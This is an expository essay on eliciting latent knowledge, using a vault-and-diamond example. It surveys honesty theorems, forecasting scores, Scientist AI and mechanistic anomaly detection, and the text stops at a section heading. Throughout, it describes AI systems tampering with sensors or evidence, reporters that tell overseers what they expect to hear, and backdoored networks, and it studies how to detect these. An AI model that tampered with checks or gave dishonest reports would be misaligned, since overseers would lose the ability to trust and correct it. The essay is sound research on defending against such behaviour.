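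ARC's official problem statement avoids the difficulty in another way, by forbidding only answers that the model "unambiguously" knows are worse. If that means "knows under every sharpening", the strategy in the table is a solution. The problem is then much closer to being well posed, but a strategy can solve it and still report to the owners of both vaults that their diamonds are safe.

### When the disaster is clear but the knowledge is not

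An ELK question can be ambiguous because of the world or because of the model. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. It is debatable whether the slow replacement is a robbery, so that ambiguity comes from the world. In the table above, the diamond is clearly gone from both vaults and the only doubt is whether the predictor knew, so the ambiguity comes from the model.

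The argument that border cases are harmless applies to the slow theft but not to the table. It works because people in a good future are clearly safe, so overseers can reject any future where this is unclear. There is no similar connection between how bad an outcome is and how clearly the predictor knows about it. As the problem statement is written, a clear disaster doesn't count as a failure if it is unclear whether the predictor knows about it.

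Such cases also might not be rare. If the owner uses the reporter to screen the plans that the vault's AI considers, the AI's search will favour any plan for which the reporter wrongly answers that all is well. Once a strategy has no clear failures left, the remaining wrong answers will be in cases where the predictor didn't know or where it is debatable whether it knew, and the search could find both kinds.

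One possible repair is to let the reporter say "the diamond is safe" only if the predictor represents the diamond as safe under every sharpening. Predictors A and B each represent the theft in one sense, so the reporter couldn't say this in either case. If the thief had completely fooled the predictor, it would still represent the diamond as safe, and the reporter could say so. The rule therefore doesn't require information that the predictor lacks.

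Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar practical measure, which is to train several reporters by different methods and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They warn that this stops making sense if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms or simply for differing from the others. Both versions could also produce too many false alarms. A predictor with very alien concepts might not clearly represent the diamond as safe even on an uneventful night, and then the owner would never get a "yes".

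### What each sceptical claim would do to the problem

Suppose first that only the degree claim is true, and that knowledge has a single scale. The sharpenings are then thresholds on that scale. A model that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.8, so a strategy that fails on a predictor at the higher threshold also fails on it at the lower one. If there is a strictest admissible threshold, the pattern in the table can't occur. If the strategy fails at that threshold, the predictor it fails on is a clear counterexample, and if it doesn't, the strategy succeeds under at least one sharpening. ELK is then a series of well-posed problems, one for each threshold, and a solution for a low threshold also works for all higher ones. The pattern returns if there are several scales, which is how predictors A and B differ.

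If the observer claim is true, the ELK problem is incompletely stated, because whether a strategy elicits what the predictor knows depends on which family of decoders we use to define knowledge. Once we name a family, the question has an answer, but the choice affects how useful that answer is. With a narrow family, a predictor that masks the theft well enough from those decoders doesn't count as knowing about it, so a reporter that doesn't mention the theft hasn't failed. With a family as permissive as the one in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, even a random network might count as knowing about the theft.

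The claim that latent knowledge is a fiction doesn't change the worst-case problem if the facts about the predictor still determine the right answer. If two interpretations of the predictor are equally good but disagree about the diamond, we can treat them as two sharpenings, or ways of making "latent knowledge" precise.

If eliminativism is right and no model knows anything, no model ever gives an answer that it knows is worse. Every strategy then meets ARC's main condition, even one that trains the reporter to answer "yes" to everything. The problem would be well posed but trivial, and solving it would not make the vault any safer.

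### A formal version of the problem

Friedl and colleagues avoid choosing between sharpenings by assuming that each agent has definite beliefs. They represent these with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include ordinary facts, the agent's decisions and the reward it gets in training. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes the environment as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's real value. It is honest if no other value is more probable under the agent's diagram, given what the agent observes.

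Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with football referees. One referee correctly believes that the linesmen are 99% accurate, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Another has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, and overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but not truthful, the first because of missing information and the second because of a bad model of the situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the observations determine the right answer and the agent is capable enough, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

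Even once we have settled what the agent believes, we still have to choose what counts as an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues note that a question about a variable could be a request for the agent's credence, an average value or its best guess, and they choose the best guess. Suppose an agent thinks the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.4, in a thief's bag with probability 0.35 and abroad with probability 0.25. By this standard, the honest answer is "in the vault" if the owner asks where the diamond is, but "no" if the owner asks whether it is in the vault.

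Their two main theorems are about agents trained on feedback from an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the evaluator says the diamond is present whenever something sparkles on the pedestal, and in some training cases the agent's observations make it 80% likely that the sparkling object is glass. The agent gets more reward by agreeing with the evaluator than by giving its own best guess, so every agent that behaves optimally in training is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, meaning a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.

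The second theorem is an impossibility result, which covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well. The result depends mainly on this assumption, which means that, for all the developers know, training could return any optimal agent, including the evaluation simulator.

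The framework requires shared variables, questions that refer unambiguously to them, and an agent that is right about what it observes. The first theorem also assumes that there is a single decision, that this decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the reward, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The result holds for almost all such environments.

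So the theorems show how hard ELK is if it is well posed, but they can't show that it is well posed. Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside but acknowledge that it may make ELK difficult even to define for advanced AI systems. They ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model".

Their definition also has a weakness that ARC's doesn't. If two diagrams describe an agent's beliefs equally well, but one makes it likely that the diamond is gone and the other that it is there, no answer is honest under both. The true answer always satisfies ARC's condition, because that condition is about knowledge.

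### Whether capable agents must have a causal model

The assumption that agents have causal models has theoretical support. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If performance alone can establish what an agent's model is, the sceptic's claim that latent knowledge has no principled definition is harder to defend.

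A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether the diamond is in the vault, and earns a point if it is right. If we leave the vault alone, the diamond is there with probability *p*, which we don't know. We tell the agent that we will leave the vault alone with probability *q* and otherwise remove the diamond. The diamond is then there with probability *qp*, so the best bet is "yes" if *qp* is more than 1/2. We can learn *p* from the agent's bets alone by varying *q* and finding where the bet changes. If it changes at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

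Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes. They mix interventions on many variables and find where the agent's best decision changes. From this they recover the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may leave out weak causal links. The proof assumes the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. Forecasting tasks meet this condition, so the result can apply to something like the SmartVault's predictor.

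This answers part of the observer claim, because nobody has to choose a probe or look inside the network, and two researchers who apply the procedure to the same optimal agent will recover the same model. But the sceptic still has at least three replies.

The procedure shows only what someone could work out from the agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but information can be present without being usable, as with the camera feed that contains everything the predictor could infer from it. Friedl and colleagues go further and restate the theorem as a claim about the agent's "subjective representation", but a sceptic can reject that step.

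The theorem also concerns general relationships, whereas ELK is about particular cases. A predictor's behaviour across many situations might encode how thieves, fakes and cameras affect one another, yet leave open whether the predictor has inferred a theft from tonight's footage. Friedl and colleagues close this gap by assuming that agents make the best possible use of their models.

Finally, the recovered model describes whichever variables the researcher chose to intervene on, such as cells or objects in the Game of Life. The result therefore doesn't establish that the predictor shares any human concepts, and some people think ELK requires shared concepts.

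Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. Their procedure offers an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first move indicates which one is more achievable. From many such choices, they estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and always succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is then at most:

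√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For example, if *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1. With 401 sub-goals it is at most 0.05. So even a rather unreliable agent has to encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action don't have to. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its behaviour.

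Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it. They make no "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows". They also distinguish their result from older theorems that attribute beliefs and desires to anyone who chooses consistently, because it may be possible to fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random.

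If we assume that an agent acts nearly as well as it could according to some model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This comes close to defining an agent's beliefs by its behaviour. But it assumes that the agent has a model consistent with its behaviour, and a sceptic may doubt this for many real networks.

The 2025 theorem also covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, which is a drawback when the aim is to learn about hidden facts. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observable environments.

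These theorems are most useful to a defender of ELK when the predictor is close to ideal. Any reasonable account of such a predictor's beliefs must be close to the truth, so rival accounts can't disagree much about questions that the evidence settles. The sharpenings would then mostly agree, so the choice among them would matter less. But the worst-case standard doesn't let the builder assume an ideal predictor. The breaker can describe one that forecasts very well on ordinary nights but is only moderately good at anticipating thieves, and what it believes about thefts could still be indeterminate.

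## Asking for predicted consequences instead of knowledge

The vault's owner can ask the predictor what an inspector would find on opening the vault, even if there is no fact of the matter about what the predictor believes about a theft. This is an operational target, a goal defined by measurable behaviour or statistics rather than by what the model knows. The owner trains the predictor to output a probability that the inspector will find the diamond, sends the inspector in, and scores the forecast against the result. The owner doesn't have to choose a threshold for knowing, a decoder, or an interpretation of the network's internal states.

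### Scoring a forecast

Some ways of scoring forecasts reward exaggeration. Let *p* be the forecast, and let *y* be 1 if the inspector finds the diamond and 0 if not. Suppose the penalty is the distance between *p* and *y*. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is lowest when *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

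The Brier score squares the distance instead, so the penalty is (*p* − *y*)². If the forecaster's real probability is *q*, the expected penalty is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one proper, because a forecaster can do no better than to report their real probability.

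The quantity *q* can be how often inspectors find the diamond in cases that look the same to the predictor, instead of the forecaster's degree of belief. This avoids the sceptic's possible objection that degrees of belief are what is in dispute. By the same algebra, the predictor has the lowest average penalty over those cases when it outputs that frequency. Training can therefore push the outputs towards the right numbers whether or not the predictor has beliefs.

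Asking for predicted consequences also removes the need to distinguish a predictor that leaves out something it computed from one that never computed it, because both get the same penalty for a bad forecast. Friedl and colleagues note that developers can train an agent to answer truthfully about variables the developers can observe. Their impossibility theorem is about evaluators who would make mistakes outside training.

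### Three plans

Suppose the owner is considering three plans for running the vault, and the predictor gives these forecasts:

| Plan | Camera shows the diamond | Inspector finds the diamond | Where the diamond really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | In the vault |
| B | 0.98 | 0.02 | Gone |
| C | 0.98 | 0.97 | Gone |

Plan B tampers with the camera, and the owner can detect this by comparing the two forecasts. If the camera shows the diamond with probability 0.98 and the inspector finds it with probability 0.02, the probability that the camera shows the diamond but the inspector doesn't find it is at least 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The owner can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works.

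Plan C replaces the diamond with a fake that also fools the inspector. Both forecasts are accurate, and they are the same as for plan A. Suppose the predictor has computed that the diamond will be a fake, and outputs 0.03 for the inspection as a kind of warning. The inspector reports a diamond, so the penalty is (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409, compared with 0.0009 for a forecast of 0.97. Training with this scoring rule would therefore teach the predictor not to give the warning.

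The owner could send a jeweller with better instruments, which would expose the fake in plan C but not a better fake. Asking what an inspector would see may still be very worthwhile. If 1,000 plans have a camera forecast of 0.98, and 900 are like A, 90 like B and 10 like C, then rejecting those like B cuts the share of bad plans from 10% to about 1%. The benefit would be smaller if the vault's AI found plans like C more easily than plans like A. Plans like A and C differ in why the inspector sees a diamond, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach to detecting that difference.

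### Sensors that nobody installs

The owner can score forecasts only for plans that someone carries out. If the owner rejects every plan with an inspection forecast below 0.95, nobody tests the forecast of 0.02 for plan B. The owner could carry out a few rejected plans as a check and lose some diamonds, but this would be unacceptable if a bad plan could kill people. So the owner has to trust that a predictor that forecasts well for accepted plans also forecasts well for rejected ones. ELK has the same difficulty with reporters that agree on all the training data. Asking about the inspector still has an advantage, because the question has a clear meaning even when nobody learns the answer.

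Many people have suggested relying on extra observations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest and, according to its *ELK prize results*, paid $274,000 for 56 of them. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines several ideas of this kind and describes how each could fail. It claims only that these failures are possible, and allows that the ideas may work in practice.

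One idea is to hold back some sensors, so that the predictor never has to forecast their readings. People see these readings before they label the training data, so they may notice tampering they would otherwise have missed. But the reporter could become a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and then what a human would conclude from them. It would not need information about which sensors exist, since it could predict what a possible sensor would show and simulate a human seeing that too.

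A more ambitious idea is to install sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then ask it about many sensors that nobody has installed. But every sensor in the training data was real, and a predictor with a good model of the vault may detect that the sensor in the question doesn't exist. It might then take the description as evidence that something odd has happened to the data, and predict whatever usually follows from that.

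Even a sensible answer about what an extra sensor would show might not reveal what is in the vault. Suppose the vault's AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. It would have tampered with the extra sensor too, so the correct prediction is a false reading.

### Experiments after the event

People could also investigate once the plan is complete. Another AI might design an experiment for them, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. This fails if the plan has also compromised the experimental equipment or the instruments that record the result.

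The experiment could also create the evidence it is supposed to find. An AI rewarded for revealing tampering might tamper with an honest camera and then point to the result. One response is to count steps, on the assumption that it takes fewer steps to reveal existing tampering than to fake it. In ARC's counterexample, an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering can undo its work in *N* steps. A simple attempt takes 200 steps to carry out and 10 to undo. But 3,100 steps of tampering would take 300 to undo, which is more than the 200 needed for a simple attempt from scratch, so the most heavily compromised vault would look the safest.

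A related idea is to look at slightly altered versions of the plan. If a plan makes the camera show a false picture of a diamond, a small change might make the camera show something impossible, which anyone would notice. But an AI could begin by calculating a hash of its next 50,000 actions (a short code computed from them) and installing a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match. Any altered plan would then stop before it tampered with anything. This is an extreme case, but in a chaotic environment small changes could make a plan fail for more ordinary reasons.

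### What better-informed people would conclude

The predictor could forecast what people would conclude after investigating more thoroughly, instead of forecasting a measurement. Some contest entrants imagined a series of overseers, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, each more careful than the last, whose judgements eventually become correct. Developers would train the model on the judgements of the first *N* overseers and hope that it learned to give the correct answer directly.

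The Alignment Research Center replied that the model might learn to simulate some later overseer who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Developers could label each judgement with the overseer's number and then ask about a very high number. But the model may then learn how the training data was produced, and behave badly when given a number that this process could never have produced. Asking about such a number is much like asking about a sensor that doesn't exist.

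A model that predicts what overseer 50 would conclude is a human simulator by design. It isn't dishonest, because the question is about that overseer's conclusion. But the owner may misread "overseer 50 would conclude that the diamond is safe" as "the diamond is safe". In plan C, the first statement can be true and the second false if the plan has compromised all the evidence the overseer would gather. The overseer would notice the fake evidence if given an accurate account of what the predictor had worked out, but producing that account is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

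Rewarding a reporter for answers that are useful to people, such as answers that help a person predict the rest of the video, doesn't avoid this. The human simulator has already used the predicted video to choose answers that make sense of it to a human. In plan C, a person told that the diamond is safe will correctly expect to see a diamond, while one told that it is gone may expect an empty pedestal.

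Christiano and colleagues propose their own way to defer to later judgement on questions that people today can't answer, such as what would be good in the distant future. An AI considers many possible futures, and you choose the person in them you would most like to hand the decision to. You might choose yourself tomorrow, in a future where you have eaten and nothing bad has happened to you. The AI then predicts whom that person would choose, continues this way for a long time, and takes the action it predicts the last person would like best. Each person judges only a short step, so nobody has to evaluate the distant future from the present.

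The AI mostly has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use these, so it would not have to predict those later opinions in detail. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy in the meantime is relatively easy, and that people are content to wait. Small errors could build up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already rely on such a chain, because what they do each day affects who they will be the next day.

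This proposal still relies on ELK. At each step, someone has to ask whether the candidates are as they appear, since otherwise a convincing video of a happy, thoughtful person could win the vote. Christiano and colleagues also want people in one future to judge another, so that an AI can't improve a future's score by making its inhabitants easy to please.

It also needs some way to decide whose later judgement is better. Christiano and colleagues' check for subtle manipulation, which treats conclusions as suspect if they are rare across similar futures, could get this wrong. If most mixtures of gases in the air slowly made people irrational, sound judgement would be rare, and the check would favour the conclusions of the irrational majority. They suggest giving more weight to futures in which people live in conditions like those they are adapted to. That seems sensible, but it requires a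 substantive choice about which people to trust, which cannot be derived from a scoring rule.

### Scientist AI

A different approach keeps the question about the diamond and changes how the system represents it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals and to answer questions only with probabilities. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is.

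The design separates "X is true" from "someone says X". If a guard writes in a logbook that the diamond is safe, the system observes only that the guard wrote this. It treats whether the diamond is safe as a latent variable, an unobserved fact that might help explain the entry, along with others such as the guard's intentions. The owner can then ask about the diamond itself.

For example, suppose the diamond is safe with probability 0.9. The guard writes "the diamond is safe" with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't. The probability of that entry is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915, and a system that imitates logbooks would learn this number. Given that entry, the probability that the diamond is safe is 0.855/0.915, or about 0.93.

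Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want every training record to be marked either as a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or as a statement that someone made, with its source and date. When a record says that someone wrote X, the system has to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation.

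Their definition counts a system as honest if its outputs approximate the Bayesian posterior, regardless of what the network believes or whether the posterior is mistaken. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from a chosen starting distribution and a fixed body of data. The definition covers claims about things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions, because whether the posterior probability of such a claim is below 0.1 is a mathematical fact, given the starting distribution and the data.

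But exact posteriors are generally too hard to compute, so overseers can't score an answer about the diamond against the posterior the way they can score a forecast against an inspection. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective that only the posterior can minimize. Overseers can also check whether answers are consistent. If a theft has probability 0.1, and the inspector finds the diamond with probability 0.02 after a theft and 0.97 otherwise, the overall probability of finding it has to be 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.875. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models that weren't trained with that objective, using hidden facts they have to infer from context, but a human simulator that reasoned consistently would also pass.

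### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scientist AI also deals with a weakness of scoring rules: a forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose the guards give up if they hear that the inspector probably won't find the diamond. If the system announces a probability of 0.02 that the inspector will find it, the guards leave and the real probability becomes 0.02. If it announces 0.9, they stay and the real probability is 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate once announced, but the expected Brier penalty is about 0.02 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Developers who selected systems by their Brier penalties would favour a system whose forecast brought about the theft.

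Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out any training signal based on the effects of the system's own answers. If several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, a separate program with rules that people can inspect would choose between them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests asking what would happen if the system's answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it at once.

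However, such hypothetical questions sometimes have no definite answer. The probability of a reading given that a sensor exists is the probability of both, divided by the probability that the sensor exists. If the system is certain that there is no such sensor, this is 0/0, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a hidden agent could exploit this freedom, and recommends avoiding questions whose assumptions contradict what the system has learned. That would rule out questions about some of the hypothetical sensors that might interest the owner.

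### What the latent variable means

Scientist AI doesn't need a definition of what a network knows, but the variable labelled "the diamond is safe" has to be about the diamond. Bengio and colleagues accept that the label's wording alone doesn't guarantee this.

The logbook shows why. Suppose another model has a variable with the same label, but it tracks whether the guard *believes* the diamond is safe. This variable is true with probability 0.95, and the guard makes the entry with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.25 if it isn't. The chance of an entry is again 0.915, so both models fit the logbook equally well. But after an entry, this model gives "the diamond is safe" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.93.

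Bengio and colleagues reply that a large and varied body of data would expose the wrong meaning. The same claim appears in paraphrases, translations and contradictory reports, and has consequences for measurements. A variable that tracked the guard's belief would explain the logbook but not the readings from a set of scales. A theory that made up for this with extra assumptions would be longer, and the starting distribution gives longer theories less probability. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption for experiments to test, for example by checking whether the system gives the same answer when someone rewords a claim.

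This reply seems good for thefts that leave some trace in the data. Plan C is harder, because "the diamond is safe" and "every check will find that the diamond is safe" fit the same records. A preference for short theories may still favour the right meaning, since real diamonds explain the readings more simply than coordinated appearances do. But this is much the same appeal to simplicity as in the debate about translating a predictor's concepts, so the definition problem remains, now as a question about what the latent variables mean.

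The move could still prevent some ontology mismatches. A reporter has to translate the concepts of a predictor that already exists, whereas Scientist AI uses statements in ordinary language while it learns, and training favours the statements that help to explain the data. But the system might forecast less accurately than one that is free to use alien concepts, and ARC's version of the problem doesn't allow that loss of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system could in principle match the predictive power of ordinary language models, but they haven't tested this.

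They also acknowledge that the network's hidden layers might contain conclusions that never reach its stated answers. By their definition, such a system could still be suitably cautious, so they don't claim to have fully solved ELK. Their safety argument doesn't need a full solution, because it concerns disasters that would require either many coordinated wrong answers or very large errors, and training gives the system no reason to produce either. The vault's owner has less protection, since one moderately overconfident answer about plan C could be enough to lose the diamond.

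## Flagging anomalies instead of asking questions

Plans A and C lead to the same forecasts for different reasons, since the diamond stays in the vault under plan A and a very good fake replaces it under plan C. If researchers could detect that the reason for a forecast had changed, the owner could reject plan C without asking the predictor anything about diamonds.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason. Like predicting what an inspector will find, this is an operational target. Mallen and colleagues made one attempt at it by searching for unusual internal activity in quirky models.

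### Where the idea came from

Christiano and colleagues first raised the idea in an appendix to their 2021 report, as a way to tell the direct translator from the human simulator. People expect a reporter's answers to follow ordinary regularities, such as that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there in a minute. Both reporters can meet this expectation, the direct translator because the predictor's own picture of the world contains objects that stay where they are, and the human simulator because it searches for a consistent story that fits the evidence. A training method that could detect this difference might favour the direct translator even when both give the same answers.

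They suggested thinking of a reason as a way to verify that a property holds. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check. But if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at ten minutes" and another represents "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", a large weight between them is a much shorter explanation of why they agree. This approach probably excited them most, though they admitted they had no good answer to the question "what are reasons?"

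Christiano developed the idea in a November 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. This approach drops the reporter, and the question becomes why the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe.

### How the procedure would work

1. **Collect trusted cases.** These are situations in which the diamond appears safe and people are confident that it really is.
2. **Explain the forecasts.** An undisturbed diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, with views from different cameras that agree and hardly change over time. The explanation has to show how the network's weights, given typical inputs, produce this pattern.
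3. **Test new cases.** If the explanation doesn't account for a new forecast of a safe-looking diamond, flag it.

The explanation that training made the predictor match reality isn't enough, because it applies equally when the predictor correctly forecasts what a compromised camera will show.

Suppose a diamond normally looks the same on camera from day to day because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, which small disturbances can't change. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would need a new explanation, because a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

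Part of this can be stated statistically. Let *f(x)* be the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe on input *x*, and *E[f]* its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x\**, the quantity to explain is *f(x\*)* − *E[f]*. If the average is 0.60 and a new plan gets 0.98, the difference is 0.38. If the mechanisms behind ordinary variation, such as whether the doors are locked, account for 0.35 of this, they explain 92% of the difference. If they account for only 0.05, they explain 13%. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag inputs that are processed normally and miss ordinary-looking inputs that are processed in a new way.

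A real network probably has many mechanisms, and a full explanation of the trusted cases may include tampering as a rare possibility. Christiano therefore proposes choosing a small number *ε* larger than tampering's share of the effect. A set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − *ε* of the effect on the trusted cases. The rule flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

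Suppose locks account for 70% of the effect, guards for 29.5% and tampering for 0.5%, and *ε* is 1%. Without tampering, the other mechanisms still explain 99.5%, so they are a plausibly good set, and the rule flags any forecast that depends on tampering. Without guards, the rest explain only 70.5%, so every plausibly good set includes guards, and the rule accepts forecasts that depend on them. The rule makes this distinction without anyone having to identify which mechanism is tampering.

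### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned some of these ideas into experiments. Each case has a real outcome and several measurements of it. In trusted cases, the measurements always match the outcome. In other cases, all the measurements may be positive because the outcome is good (a real positive) or even though it is bad (a fake positive, which counts as tampering). During training, the detectors had no labels showing which positives were fake.

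| Dataset | Good outcome | Measurements | Training cases | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "Diamond" object remains in a Python list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transactions | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a revised version | 5,313 | 2% |
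| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its test results | 113,560 | 4.5% |

The last dataset uses "tampering" loosely. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. It passes for the wrong reason, even though nobody has interfered with the tests.

The researchers started with language models that they had trained to predict the measurements. As simple baselines, they trained a model on the trusted cases alone, or used the measurement predictor's own confidence. They compared these with four main techniques:

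- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering may leave one sensor showing a diamond and another showing none.
- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from all other positives, in the hope that fake ones look stranger than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the direction in the activations that tracks whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases.
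- **Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the model's overall judgement on everything except the untrusted positives, so that it might come to rely on the real outcome instead of on clues about tampering.

As in the experiments with quirky models, the score was AUROC, which here measures how well a technique ranks real positives above fake ones. On the diamond dataset, all four techniques beat the baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines. No technique beat them on function correctness. The model was also much worse at predicting individual measurements there (0.77 on the same kind of scale, against 0.97 for the diamonds), which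 may partly explain the result.

These scores measure how well the detectors track the outcome, which is not quite the same as tracking the reasons the measurements are positive. Exclusion fine-tuning was supposed to work by separating the network's computation of the outcome from its clues about tampering. But a version that left out part of the method scored 0.90, and Roger and colleagues concluded that the intended explanation was probably wrong. They also removed cases from the diamond test set in which the diamond was present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. It is hard to say whether such a measurement is positive for the normal reason.

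### Later detectors and later theory

Erik Jenner and colleagues proposed building harder benchmarks and better methods without first seeking a principled definition of "reasons". Many such experiments use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger such as a small checkerboard in a picture. Christiano had recommended backdoors because the model then has two clearly different mechanisms for the same output, and researchers know which one produced it.

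*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports strong results on some tasks, but no detector it tested worked across all the models and tasks. It concludes that the methods may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, did better with a statistical test of whether two outputs share a mechanism. They make many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, they record the network's loss on some trusted examples and on a new example, treating the network's original answer to the new example as correct. If the same mechanism produces both outputs, changes that disrupt one should tend to disrupt the other.

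For example, suppose five changes to the weights give losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If the losses on a new picture are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, and the trusted picture helps explain the new output. If they are 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the correlation is −0.1. The method combines these correlations across the trusted examples, and a low total signals an anomaly.

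On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, the method averaged an effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it ranked backdoored outputs above normal ones at least 98% of the time. This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes tell whether a network is using the same mechanism without interpreting the network. But backdoors are a favourable test because someone has deliberately added a second mechanism, whereas a predictor might use much of the same mechanism to forecast a real diamond and a fake.

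Theoretical work has moved more slowly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's agenda and says it is mostly "on the back burner". It adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture".

ARC has concentrated instead on what it means to explain a computation. It wants "mechanistic" estimates of a network's behaviour, which never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. For example, suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 score +1, the average score of those 1,000 is 0.04. An ordinary estimate for all the numbers would also be 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start at 0, on the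 assumption that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 checks would then raise it only to 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well on average as sampling. ARC's researchers already have a method that beats sampling for one simple kind of network with random inputs. If the principle holds more widely, they could judge an explanation by how accurate its estimates are, which would make "explanation" much less vague. But that standard would not by itself determine when two explanations are the same.

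Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what causes a regularity. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. He thinks neural network behaviour very likely has good explanations, but gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable.

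### How similar two reasons have to be

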